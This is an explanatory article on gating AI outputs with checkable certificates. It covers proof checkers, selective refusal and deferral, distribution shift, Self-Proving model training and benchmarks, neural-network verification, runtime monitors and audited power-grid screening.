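# When a correct AI cannot prove its answer: refusing, deferring or answering unverified on unfamiliar inputs

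## Certificates, checkers and unfamiliar inputs

Some AI systems produce a certificate with each answer, which is evidence that a separate, simpler program can check to confirm that the answer is correct. An operator who lets answers take effect only after they pass this check has strong protection against wrong ones. But a system can reach the right answer and still fail to produce a certificate for it, and such failures may become common on inputs unlike those its developers had in mind. Somebody then has to decide what to do with an unconfirmed answer that may well be right. Work on this problem draws on the theory of interactive proofs, research into classifiers that may decline to answer, and the engineering of machines such as aircraft, which cannot simply switch off whenever an answer is uncertain.

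### A worked case

Suppose a model receives the numbers 84 and 30 and outputs 6 as their greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides both. It also outputs the pair (−1, 3). A small program then checks that 6 is positive, that 6 divides both numbers (84 = 6·14 and 30 = 6·5), and that 84·(−1) + 30·3 = −84 + 90 = 6. All three conditions hold, so it accepts the answer.

These tests prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30. The divisions show that 6 is a common divisor, so it remains to rule out a larger one. Let d be any common divisor of 84 and 30. Then d divides every multiple of 84 and every multiple of 30, so it also divides the sum 84·(−1) + 30·3, which is 6. A number that divides 6 cannot be larger than 6. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses this argument as one of its introductory examples. The argument is appealing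 because checking it doesn't require knowing how the model arrived at 6 or how often it gets such questions right.

The program rejects every wrong answer, whatever pair comes with it. If the model outputs 12 with the pair (−2, 6), the sum is 12, but 12 does not divide 30. If it outputs 3, then 3 divides both numbers, but every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6, so no pair can produce 3. The program must also check that the answer is positive. Otherwise it would accept −6 with the pair (1, −3), since −6 divides both numbers and 84 − 90 = −6.

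Now suppose the model outputs the right answer, 6, with the pair (1, −3). The signs are reversed, so the sum is −6 instead of 6, and the program rejects the output. The answer is still correct, but the only evidence the program had for it was bad. As McConnell and colleagues note, a rejection means that either the answer is faulty or only the certificate is, and the user treats the answer as untrusted in both cases. There were infinitely many valid certificates, including (−1, 3), (4, −11) and (−6, 17).

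With numbers this small, the program could compute the divisor itself. Certificates are useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. McConnell and colleagues report that in 1993 a researcher wrote to the developers of LEDA, a software library of algorithms, about a program that tested whether a network could be drawn without crossing lines. The program had answered no for a network that the researcher had drawn with no crossings, and the letter included the drawing. The developers took some days to find the bug, then rebuilt the program to return evidence for either answer. For a yes, it gave a crossing-free layout, and for a no, it gave a part of the network that makes such a layout impossible.

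### The terms

In the divisor case, the model is the prover, the AI system that gives the answer and tries to produce a certificate for it. The small program is the checker, which researchers usually call a verifier. A proof gate is a rule that lets an output take effect only if the checker accepts its certificate.

Computer scientists have studied this division of labour since the 1980s as interactive proofs. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a paper on AI safety, gives the usual definition of an interactive proof as a protocol between a weak checker, which must run in reasonable (polynomial) time and may make random choices, and a prover with unlimited computing power. The checker can question the prover over several rounds. The divisor case is among the simplest such protocols, because the prover sends a single message and the checker asks no questions.

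One important property of a checker is soundness, which limits how often it accepts wrong answers. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines soundness as meaning that for every input, every wrong output and every possible prover, the checker accepts with probability at most s, called the soundness error. In the divisor case, s is zero. The definition assumes that the checker runs exactly as specified, which is reasonable for a few lines of arithmetic but less so for a person reading an argument. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers human checkers who make mistakes.

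A checker is complete if every correct output has a certificate that it would accept. Formally, there must be at least one prover, the "honest" one, whose certificates for correct outputs always pass. Completeness guarantees that a certificate exists, but not that a particular model will find it. For example, the divisor checker is complete, but the model that produced (1, −3) still failed.

A model's proving rate is the share of inputs, from a given distribution, on which the checker accepts its output. Soundness and completeness hold for each input separately, including inputs that nobody has tried, whereas the proving rate is an average that can be very different for a different mix of inputs. Amit and colleagues point out that a model with proving rate β must be right on at least β − s of the inputs, because wrong answers can add at most s to that rate.

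The terms coverage and selective risk come from selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines coverage as the share of inputs the classifier answers, and selective risk as the average loss on those inputs. If every mistake counts equally, selective risk is the error rate among the answers given. Most such classifiers use confidence to decide whether to answer. In the standard design, described in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025), a function scores each prediction, and the system answers only when the score reaches a threshold.

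A proof gate uses the checker's verdict instead of the score. If the system gives no answer whenever the checker rejects, its coverage equals its proving rate. Wrong answers pass the checker on at most a share s of all inputs, so the selective risk, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is at most s divided by the coverage. With s at 0.001 and coverage at 50%, that is 0.2%. If coverage falls to 1%, the same checker guarantees only that no more than 10% of accepted answers are wrong. This worst case is pessimistic because it assumes that nearly all the model's answers are wrong and pass as often as soundness allows. Still, a soundness error that looks negligible on familiar inputs may not be negligible when the model can prove almost nothing.

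### Four outcomes

An answer is right or wrong, and the checker accepts or rejects it. The divisor case supplies an example for every combination but one.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | 6 with the pair (−1, 3) | 6 with the pair (1, −3) |
| **Answer is wrong** | Cannot happen here; in general, probability at most s | 12 with the pair (−2, 6) |

Soundness keeps wrong answers from passing, so the proof gate works as intended when it blocks the 12. But it also blocks correct answers that the model fails to prove, and an operator who sees only the checker's verdict cannot tell these from errors. Such answers are not necessarily rare. A small model that Amit and colleagues trained on the divisor task was right on 98.8% of test inputs but proved its answer on only 60.3%, even though those inputs came from the same distribution as its training data.

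### Two forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift occurs when a system is used on inputs or under conditions that differ from those it was built and tested on. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, tried to standardize the terminology because researchers were using several names for the same idea and sometimes using one name for different ideas. If x is an input and y is its correct answer, a shift has occurred when the joint distribution of x and y differs between training and use. This can happen in two main ways.

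In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the rule that links inputs to right answers, P(y | x), stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then receives only cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but it looks unlike anything in the training data. For the divisor model, the equivalent would be a move from four-digit numbers to twenty-digit ones.

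In concept shift, the rule for labeling inputs changes while the inputs stay the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting news articles into local and world news. A report on a council election in Lyon is local news for a newspaper in Lyon and world news for one in Osaka. A classifier moved from the Lyon newspaper to the Osaka one can receive the same articles and get many of them wrong.

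The rule that links inputs to correct labels can change without any visible change in the inputs. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the correct label for every cat becomes "dog" and for every dog "cat", while the pictures stay the same. Without new labels, no one could tell that anything had changed. The inputs and the rule can also change together. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought this combination was rarer and considered it impossible to solve.

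The two forms of shift are harder to separate than the symbols suggest. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that when the new inputs never occurred in training, the usual measure of how far the rule has changed is not well defined. If the training data contain only photographs, they fix no rule for cartoons, so a comparison between the old rule for cartoons and the new one can give any value. Chen and Xia instead match the new inputs with old ones, mostly close neighbours, and compare the labels across each match. The resulting quantity can be estimated from samples, and it agrees with the older measure in the simple case where the inputs have not changed and each has a single fixed label.

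Tasks with a formal checker partly escape this difficulty because their rule comes from a definition, not from data. For example, the greatest common divisor of two twenty-digit numbers is the same whether or not anyone has trained a model on them. New inputs under the same rule therefore don't affect soundness, but they may lower the proving rate. If the rule changes, the checker still tests answers against the old one, so it may accept a valid certificate for an answer to a question that users no longer have.

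### What to do without a certificate

The easiest response to a rejection is to try again. Amit and colleagues suggest that the user generate a new output or look for a better model. Retrying adds no risk of accepting a wrong answer when the soundness error is zero. With a soundness error of s, the chance of accepting at least one wrong answer over k attempts can reach k times s. Retries also take time, and on an unfamiliar input they may all fail for the same reason.

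The system then has three possible responses. The first is to refuse, which means giving no answer or taking no action. A program that computes divisors can do this easily by returning a blank. For an aircraft in flight, however, doing nothing also has consequences. Such machines need a safe default, such as landing or stopping, or a simpler, already verified controller that takes over from the more capable one, as in a Simplex architecture. Using a fallback is still a form of refusal, because the uncertified output never takes effect.

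The system can also defer to a person, as when a bank's model sends a difficult loan application to a loan officer. How well this works depends on whether the person has the time and knowledge to do better than the model. Or the system can give its answer unverified, with or without a warning. Users then receive the correct answers that lacked a certificate, but they have no guarantee that any particular uncertified answer is correct.

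Refusing more inputs can make a system safer, but it also makes it less useful. El-Yaniv and Wiener observe that a classifier can achieve zero risk by rejecting every input. A system that answers everything makes all of its model's mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot compare real systems with an ideal selector, which ranks every right answer ahead of every wrong one. If the model is right on a share a of inputs, the ideal selector can answer that share without error. If it answers a larger share c, called its coverage, its accuracy falls to a/c.

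Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 inputs and can certify 600 of those answers to a checker that never accepts a wrong answer. An ideal selector would release all 900 right answers and no wrong ones, and any further answers it released would be wrong. A proof gate, which releases only certified answers, also makes no mistakes, but it answers only 600 inputs. The 400 answers it rejects include 300 right ones and 100 wrong ones, so releasing them all would lower accuracy to 90%. A confidence score might separate some of the right answers from the wrong ones, though Rabanser and Papernot find that distribution shift causes an additional loss in selectors of this kind. How many wrong answers to accept in exchange for the 300 right ones depends on the harm done by a wrong answer and the harm done by no answer, either of which can be fatal in medicine or aviation.

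## Why a model can be right and fail to prove it

The small divisor model in the previous section often found the right answer but failed to produce a valid certificate for it. Finding an answer and producing a certificate for it are separate skills. A model can be much better at one than the other, and unfamiliar inputs can widen that gap.

### Self-Proving models

*A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) uses the name Self-Proving model for a system that gives an answer and then tries to prove to a checker that the answer is correct.

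The basic definition assumes a task with one right answer per input, a checker for that task, and a distribution μ over inputs. A model is β-Self-Proving if its proving rate on inputs drawn from μ is at least β.

Soundness does not depend on μ, and it holds even against a prover that has access to the checker's code. People wrote and analysed the checker rather than training it on data, so they can establish soundness without running the model.

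Replacing μ with another input distribution therefore does not affect soundness, but it can lower the proving rate, even to zero. In *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture on this work, Paradise (2026) notes that in practice a model only needs to handle "natural" inputs, and treats nature as an unknown distribution that developers can sample from. A proving rate measured on such a sample applies only to that distribution.

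Completeness doesn't help here, because it applies to an ideal honest prover, which a trained model only approximates. Amit and colleagues point out that classical proof systems give no guarantee for a prover that is "almost honest".

### How a model learns to prove its answers

Transcript Learning, the simpler of the two training methods that Amit and colleagues propose, teaches the model to imitate a prover that already works. The developer draws inputs from μ and runs an honest prover against the checker on each one. The record of each run, called a transcript, contains the answer, the checker's questions and the prover's replies, and always ends in acceptance. The divisor checker asks no questions, so for the input 84 and 30 the transcript is just the answer 6 and the pair (−1, 3).

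The model generates its output one token at a time, where a token is a small unit of text such as a digit, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training on a transcript then goes as follows:

1. For each token that the honest prover sent, compute the probability that the model gives it, based on everything that came before.
2. Compute the gradient of the logarithm of that probability, which is the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises it fastest.
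3. Add up these gradients and multiply the sum by the product of all the probabilities, which is the model's chance of reproducing the prover's whole side of the transcript.
4. Move the parameters a small step in the resulting direction.

On average, these steps increase the model's agreement with the honest prover, meaning the probability that both send exactly the same answer and replies. Agreement is never higher than the proving rate, because the checker accepts every matching transcript. It can be much lower, because the checker also accepts some transcripts that don't match. For 84 and 30, for example, a model that returns (4, −11) passes the checker but does not match an honest transcript that contains (−1, 3).

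Amit and colleagues also prove that Transcript Learning reaches a proving rate of 1 − ε, in expectation, after enough transcripts. The number required grows with the square of 1/ε, so halving the permitted failure rate takes four times as many. It also grows with the square of the number of tokens the prover sends, so shorter certificates need fewer transcripts. The theorem assumes that agreement is a concave function of the parameters, so training cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. That assumption does not hold for neural networks in general, so the theorem is better read as an explanation of what makes proving hard to learn than as a guarantee about real models.

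The other method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, needs no honest prover. The developer draws an input, lets the model answer, and runs the checker's code to produce each question. If the checker accepts the finished transcript, the algorithm changes the model's parameters to make that transcript more likely; otherwise, they stay the same. On average, this raises the proving rate, not just agreement with a particular prover. But a model that proves almost nothing produces almost no accepted transcripts to learn from, so Amit and colleagues suggest starting with Transcript Learning and switching later.

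Both methods improve the model on the inputs that the developer supplies. For Transcript Learning, Amit and colleagues state that collecting transcripts by running an honest prover assumes no distribution shift between training and use. If the honest prover is too slow, a developer can sometimes choose the certificate first and build the input from it. For instance, factoring p − 1 for a large prime p is generally hard, but a developer can multiply known primes together, add 1, and keep the result if it is prime. Multiplying 2, 3 and 5 gives 30, and 31 is prime, so 31 becomes an input whose certificate is the factorization of 30. The inputs must still be distributed like those in use, and Amit and colleagues warn that a model may learn the patterns of the construction instead of a general method.

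After a shift, reinforcement learning has the advantage of needing only inputs and a checker. A developer can collect some of the new inputs and continue training on them without knowing the right answers. But a severe shift may leave the model with too few accepted transcripts to learn from.

### The divisor experiment

Amit and colleagues tested these methods on greatest common divisors with a language model of 6.3 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They trained it on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 held-out pairs. The checker's soundness error is zero, so every proved answer is right. The accuracy minus the proving rate is therefore the share of inputs on which the model was right without a valid certificate.

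| Training method | Right | Proved | Right but unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None | 99.8% |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% |
| Transcript Learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% |

Accuracy barely changes from row to row, while the proving rate ranges from 0% to 96%. The model that proves nothing is the most accurate, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have ranked it first.

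The intermediate steps in the last row come from Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor by repeated division. For 84 and 30, it computes 84 = 2·30 + 24, then 30 = 1·24 + 6, then 24 = 4·6, so the divisor is 6. Working back through the remainders gives 6 = 30 − 24 = 30 − (84 − 2·30) = −84 + 3·30, so the certificate is the pair (−1, 3). In this version of Transcript Learning, the model writes out some of these steps before the pair, but the checker receives only the pair.

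The model also needed much less training with the steps. It reached 96.0% after 100,000 iterations, whereas the reinforcement learning run lasted four million. It also seems to have learned more than how to copy the steps. When Amit and colleagues varied the number of steps shown in training, each model proved its answers for more pairs than Euclid's algorithm can finish within that number of steps.

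One plausible reason answers were easier than certificates is that the model could find many answers by a shortcut. The researchers wrote numbers in base 210, which is 2·3·5·7, so the last digit of a number shows whether 2, 3, 5 or 7 divides it. Earlier work had found that models like this one are good at finding common divisors built from the prime factors of the base. The certificate has no such shortcut because it depends on the full value of both numbers. The choice of base also affected the proving rate, but only by a few percentage points.

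### What survives a shift

How far the proving rate can fall depends on how much the inputs change. Let μ(x) be the probability of an input x in training and ν(x) its probability in use. The density ratio, ν(x)/μ(x), is how many times more often x occurs in use than it did in training. Suppose this ratio is at most B for every input. Let f(x) be the probability that the model fails to prove its answer on x. If the proving rate in training is b, then f averages 1 − b over the training inputs. In use, no input has more than B times its earlier weight, so

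failure rate in use = Σ ν(x) f(x) ≤ B · Σ μ(x) f(x) = B(1 − b).

The proving rate in use is therefore at least 1 − B(1 − b).

For the best divisor model, b is 0.96. If B is 5, the model must still prove at least 1 − 5·0.04 = 0.80 of its answers. If B is 25, the bound is 1 − 25·0.04 = 0, which guarantees nothing. This worst case is possible in principle if the model always fails on a fixed 4% of training inputs and each of these becomes 25 times as common, because they would then make up all the inputs users send.

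The bound also multiplies sampling error by B. A measured rate of 96% on 1,000 pairs has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. If the true rate were 94.8%, the guarantee at B = 5 would be 74% instead of 80%.

Even an ordinary change of inputs can produce a large density ratio. Amit and colleagues drew their training numbers log-uniformly, so numbers with one, two, three and four digits were about equally common. If users instead picked numbers uniformly from the same range, 90% would have four digits. Numbers near 10,000 would be more than nine times as common as in training, and pairs of them more than 80 times as common, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

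The actual loss could be small or serious. Pairs of four-digit numbers make up about 6% of the training pairs and 81% of the uniform pairs. If the 96% model failed only on these pairs, and equally often on each, its proving rate on uniform pairs would drop to about 48%. For twenty-digit numbers, absent from training, the density ratio has no finite limit, so the bound does not apply.

The same argument works for accuracy, as long as the right answer to each input stays the same. The 96% model was right on 98.6% of test inputs, so at B = 25 it must still be right on at least 1 − 25·0.014 = 65% of inputs, though it may be unable to prove any of its answers.

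When the proving rate falls, acceptance also becomes a weaker guarantee of correctness if the soundness error, s, is above zero. A shift in the inputs cannot raise s, but it can reduce the coverage, and the error rate among accepted answers can be as high as s divided by the coverage. If s is 0.001 and the coverage falls to 0.005, as many as 20% of the accepted answers may be wrong.

Repeating a randomized check lowers s, the probability that a false claim passes, but it also makes an imperfect prover more likely to fail when its claim is true. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a classic example in which a prover must show that two graphs, or networks of points and lines, have different structures. The checker secretly picks one of the graphs, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which one it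 was. A sufficiently capable prover can always tell if the structures differ, but has only a 50% chance of guessing correctly if they are the same. After 24 independent rounds, a false claim passes with probability 2⁻²⁴, or about one in 17 million. But a prover with a true claim must also get all 24 rounds right. If it answers each round correctly with probability 95%, and its mistakes are independent, it succeeds only 29% of the time.

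### When the prover lacks the skill

A certificate may be missing because the prover doesn't know how to produce it, because the proof system contains none for that answer, or because time runs out. Shu and colleagues designed a benchmark, Merlin-Bench, that largely isolates the prover's own shortcomings. In each of its 100 cases, a language-model agent has one attempt to prove a true claim to a checker within 600 seconds. Before including a case, the researchers confirmed that a strong model could complete the proof in time when given the solution.

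The ten models tested, all from 2026, had tools for writing and running code. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 62 cases, and Anthropic's Claude 5 Opus came next with 59. The weakest passed 22. Newer models may well do better, but these results show that capable agents can fail to prove many true claims that could feasibly be proved.

On the 40 cases that required several rounds of interaction, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 16 times, and in 8 of these it had found the right method. GPT-5.6 Terra, a less capable model, failed 31 times and had found the right method in 7. Execution errors, such as a badly formatted message or a lost record of the exchange, occurred in 44% of Sol's failures and 58% of Terra's.

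Terra passed 9 of the 40 cases with the standard instructions. It passed 14 when given practical advice, such as recording the checker's messages and leaving time for the final submission, and 22 when told how each case was built and given a suggested strategy. With a general hint about the right kind of method, Terra found a suitable approach more often but still passed only 9 cases, because more of its runs failed during execution.

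Tools mattered even more on 18 simpler cases, where a certificate takes a single message. Without code execution, Sol's passes fell from 12 to 2 and Terra's from 10 to 2. Changing an agent's instructions or removing a tool can therefore sharply lower its proving rate, even if the inputs stay the same.

### When the proof system has no certificate

More skill does not help if no certificate for the answer exists. This can happen when a task accepts approximate answers. Amit and colleagues give the example of counting the primes up to some number, where a user may accept a count that is off by a few. In their general definition, the checker must reject answers outside the tolerance with high probability, and an honest prover must be able to prove exact answers. The definition does not require that inexact answers within the tolerance be provable, so a count that is off by one may be good enough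 for the user and still have no certificate the checker would accept.

A more common example comes from neural-network verification, where the claim covers a whole region of inputs. A typical claim is that an image classifier keeps the same label however an adversary changes each pixel within a small limit. A verification tool searches for a proof or a counterexample, so it acts mainly as a prover. Users usually have to trust it as a checker too, because it reports that a claim holds without giving evidence that other software could check. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes requiring proofs for such results as a longer-term goal of the field's annual contest. Counterexamples are easier to check because the organizers can run the network on them.

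Many tools calculate bounds. They start with the range of each input and compute a range for every neuron in turn, wide enough to include every value the neuron could take. If every value in the output's range satisfies the claim, the tool has proved the claim. If not, the claim may be false, or the range may be too wide.

A network with one input x between 0 and 1 shows how this happens. Two neurons both compute max(0, x), and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0, so the claim that it never exceeds 0.5 is true. But a tool that tracks only ranges computes that each neuron lies between 0 and 1, and so that their difference lies between −1 and 1. This method can't prove the claim because it doesn't record that the two neurons always have the same value. Better methods track some of these relations, but they can also fail to prove true claims. Gokavarapu, Gadde and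 colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, call such methods incomplete, meaning that they may be unable to rule out a violation even when none exists.

The competition included a deliberately basic tool of this kind, SuperSimple, which looks for a counterexample, computes bounds, and returns "unknown" if neither settles the claim. One set of tasks concerned ACAS Xu, a group of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Of 186 claims about them, 139 were true and 47 had counterexamples. According to Ladner and colleagues, several more thorough tools proved all 139 true claims, but SuperSimple proved only 54, leaving 85 true claims unproved.

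Whether a tool can prove a true claim also depends on how the network is written. Another set of tasks included networks that researchers had rewritten in a form that is harder to analyse but computes exactly the same function. The top two tools proved all 96 true claims in this set, while SuperSimple proved 28. Rewriting a network this way cannot make a true claim about it false, so if a tool can no longer prove the claim, the cause is the network's new form.

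### When time runs out

A tool can often overcome loose bounds by splitting the region into smaller pieces. In the two-neuron example, if the tool splits the input range at 0.5, the two neurons differ by at most 0.5 on each half, which is enough to prove the claim over the whole range. A tool that keeps splitting and also uses exact methods can in principle settle every claim of this type, apart from rounding problems.

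Splitting the input range into more pieces takes more time. To prove that the output never exceeds 0.1, the same range-based method needs ten pieces. If a network had five inputs and the tool had to cut each range into ten, it would have to check 100,000 pieces. Practical tools split more selectively, but Gokavarapu and colleagues note that the running time of complete methods can grow exponentially in the worst case. A developer who wants an answer before a deadline therefore has to accept that some true claims will remain unproved.

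In the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. The scoring strongly favors no answer over a wrong one, since a correct result earns 10 points, a time-out or "unknown" earns none, and an incorrect result loses 150. Tools have improved quickly on some problems. The original attempts to verify the ACAS Xu networks took between seconds and days per claim, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 claims with a limit of 116 seconds each, so most of the earlier time-outs had nothing to do with whether the networks were safe.

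Larger networks are still hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues report a test of six image classifiers that their developers had trained to be easy to certify. Each claim was that no small change to an image's pixels would lead to a wrong label. With 1,000 seconds per claim, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 claims, or 5%. The competition then used 60 claims from this test, chosen to include many slow ones, and the best tool settled 63.3% of them. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples but proved none of the claims, while α,β-CROWN proved 27.

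Time-outs can change which model looks safer. Two of the six classifiers had the same design and task, but one was wider, with more neurons in each layer. The wider one was more accurate on unaltered images, 85.4% to 83.5%. Yet α,β-CROWN could certify only 60.3% of its answers, against 66.0% for the narrower one, and timed out on 14.3% of images, against 6.6%. If every unfinished claim were true, the wider network would be ahead, 74.6% to 72.6%. A developer who chose by certified answers alone would pick the narrower network, although the wider one may be more accurate and more robust.

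## When the certificate is valid but its premises have changed

A proof gate can also approve an unsafe action when every step in the certificate is valid but one of its premises is no longer true. The checker's soundness does not prevent this, because the checker tests outputs against a specification that may be out of date.

### Three kinds of certificate

The pair (−1, 3) proves that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 using only those numbers and the rules of arithmetic. No change in user inputs or in the world can make such a logical proof wrong. A proof that a particular neural network gives the same label throughout some region of inputs is equally secure as long as nobody alters the network.

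A proof about a physical system needs further premises. To prove that a robot always stops before it reaches a wall, an engineer has to assume something about how quickly it can brake. The proof describes a mathematical model, and *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) stresses that it shows that the real system is safe only to the extent that the model is adequate. If the floor is wet, the robot may brake more slowly than the engineer assumed and hit the wall, even though the proof contains no error.

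To give a statistical guarantee, a developer measures how often a system makes mistakes on a sample of labeled examples and infers, with a stated confidence, that its error rate in use will stay below a limit. Researchers often call this a certificate too, although it covers the error rate over many outputs and cannot confirm that any single output is correct. It usually assumes that the labeled examples and the cases in use come from the same distribution, and distribution shift directly violates that assumption.

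### Monitoring a physical model

An operator cannot prove in advance that the world will match a model, but can check whether it has matched so far. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, developed a method for deriving such checks from the safety proof itself. Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. A controller measures the level x at least once every ε seconds and sets a flow f, which is positive for filling and negative for draining. In the model, the level changes at exactly the rate f. If the tank's maximum level is m, the controller may choose any flow that satisfies

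−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

Suppose the tank holds 10 liters, now contains 9, and the controller acts at least every 2 seconds. The highest permitted flow is (10 − 9)/2 = 0.5 liters per second, which would fill the tank in 2 seconds. In general, if a tank with capacity m starts at level x ≤ m and the controller acts at least every ε seconds, the level can reach at most x + ε·(m − x)/ε = m before the controller acts again. Applying this to every control cycle proves that the modeled tank never overflows.

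A real tank may have a valve that sticks or a controller that ignores the rule. ModelPlex therefore turns the model into formulas that a computer can evaluate on sensor readings, and it also produces a proof that each formula is correct. There are three types of monitor:

- The controller monitor tests each command before it reaches the valves. If the controller asks for 0.8 liters per second when the tank contains 9 liters, the monitor blocks the command and substitutes an action already proved safe.
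- The model monitor compares successive readings. If the level was 9 and the flow was 0.5, the level one second later should be 9.5, so a reading of 9.7 does not fit the model.
- The prediction monitor allows for limited errors in the model. If the real flow can differ from the commanded one by up to 0.1, a command of 0.5 could bring the level to 9 + 2·0.6 = 10.2. The monitor blocks that command but would allow 0.4.

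Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of successive readings passes the model monitor, the latest state is safe. Each passing pair is a step the model allows, so the whole sequence is a possible run of the model. The original proof covers all such runs.

The model monitor can detect a discrepancy while the level is still acceptable, as with the reading of 9.7. An alarm that goes off when the level exceeds 10 liters would be simpler, but by then the tank has already overflowed.

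In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the approach down to the program that runs on the machine and tested it on commodity robot hardware. Their system's safety depends on the physical environment behaving as modeled, which verified monitors check at run time.

### What a monitor can and cannot detect

A monitor can reveal a forbidden command, a failed part, unexpected physical behavior or use outside the intended operating conditions, if the problem affects the readings. It does not identify the cause. A reading of 9.7 might mean that the inlet valve has stuck open, rain is falling into the tank or the sensor is faulty.

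The model monitor checks readings already taken, so the first mismatch it finds may come after the system has become unsafe. The prediction monitor is meant to prevent this, but it depends on a limit to how far the real system can depart from the model, which was 0.1 liters per second in the example. If a burst pipe adds 5 liters per second, the tank can overflow before the next reading. Mitsch and Platzer state that no safety guarantee is possible if the deviation has no limit. Without a limit, a monitor also can't rule out a brief violation between two readings.

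A monitor also depends on its sensors. If a level sensor fails but keeps producing the expected numbers, the monitor will accept them. A later extension, *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), deals with systems whose sensors only partly reveal the true state.

Monitors can also raise false alarms. Clocks drift and sensors have errors, so a monitor that requires the level to be exactly 9.5 would raise an alarm almost constantly. Developers can include the expected errors in the model and prove safety for that broader model, but the controller then has to be more cautious. Even then, a mismatch means only that the proof no longer covers the system, which may still be safe. ModelPlex responds to a mismatch by switching to a fallback action, whose safety again depends on the size of the deviation.

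### Screening a power grid

Statistical guarantees have no physical model to compare with the readings, so a shift can be harder to notice. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) gives a detailed example from electricity transmission. Grid operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single component. When a line fails, its power flows through other lines and may overload them. To rule out such overloads with certainty, an operator must run a full power-flow calculation for every possible line outage and repeat them all each time the grid's operating point changes.

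Because this is slow, operators use a quick linear approximation to give each outage a danger score. They skip outages with low scores and run the full calculation on the rest. A developer can add a statistical guarantee by using historical data to find the highest score threshold at which no more than a share α (the risk budget) of the skipped outages caused overloads. Manoharan mostly set α to 15%.

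This guarantee holds only if a given score still carries the same risk. When demand rises or a new controller runs the grid closer to its limits, outages with the same score become more dangerous. The relation between score and overload changes because the score omits much of the grid's state. With respect to the full state, this is only covariate shift, since the laws of electricity have not changed. In simulations, the share of skipped outages that caused overloads reached between 50% and 86% on two of three public test grids.

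Manoharan also tried an adaptive threshold, which changes in response to observed overloads. It helped, but on PEGASE, a test grid with 1,354 nodes, it could not bring the overload rate below roughly 50%. Of the outages that caused overloads under stress, 97% had scores that predicted none, so no threshold could separate them from the safe ones. Adding a 10% safety margin to the score did not help.

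Another option is to allow for shift in advance. Gokavarapu and colleagues prove that a model's average loss in use is at most its average loss in training plus ρ·L, where ρ is an upper bound on how far the inputs have moved on average and L is an upper bound on how quickly the loss can change as an input moves. If ρ is 0.05 and L is 2, the average loss can rise by at most 0.1. But the operator needs a valid value for ρ, and the correct answer for each input must not change. Similarly, reweighting the historical grid data would require the density ratio, which is unknown when a new controller causes the shift.

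### Auditing fresh samples

Manoharan's solution is to collect new evidence at every operating point. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the quick danger score for every outage.
2. Choose a random sample of outages, ignoring their scores, and run the full calculation on each.
3. Start with the strictest threshold and look at the sampled outages that it would skip. Accept the threshold if they show, with the required confidence, that no more than a share α of all the outages it would skip cause overloads. Then try the next threshold, and stop at the first one that fails.
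4. Run the full calculation on every outage above the last accepted threshold, and skip the unsampled ones below it.

The confidence calculation is simplest when the sample contains no overloads. If more than 15% of the skippable outages caused overloads, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 15 would be below 0.85¹⁵, or about 9%. Fifteen results without an overload are therefore enough for 90% confidence that the rate is no higher than 15%. Manoharan's experiments required at least 27 because the procedure tried eight sample sizes and had to allow for the extra chances of error.

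With probability at least 1 − δ (90% when δ is 10%), the overload rate among all skippable outages is within the budget α. This holds for any shift and any scoring method because the operator samples from the same outages that the guarantee covers. A poor score makes the procedure run more calculations but does not invalidate the result. The unchecked outages could contain all the overloads, so if the audit covers a fraction f of the skippable outages, the limit for the rest rises to α/(1 − f). For a budget of 15% and an audit of 20%, that is 18.75%.

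The results on PEGASE under shift, again with a 15% budget, show how large the difference can be.

| Screening method | Skipped outages that caused overloads | Full calculations run |
|---|---|---|
| Skip if the score predicts no overload | 33.5% | 1% |
| Same, with a 10% margin | 33.6% | 1% |
| Threshold from historical data | 67.1% | 0% |
| Check only the highest scores | 6.8% | 47% |
| Random audit | 1.1% | 47% |

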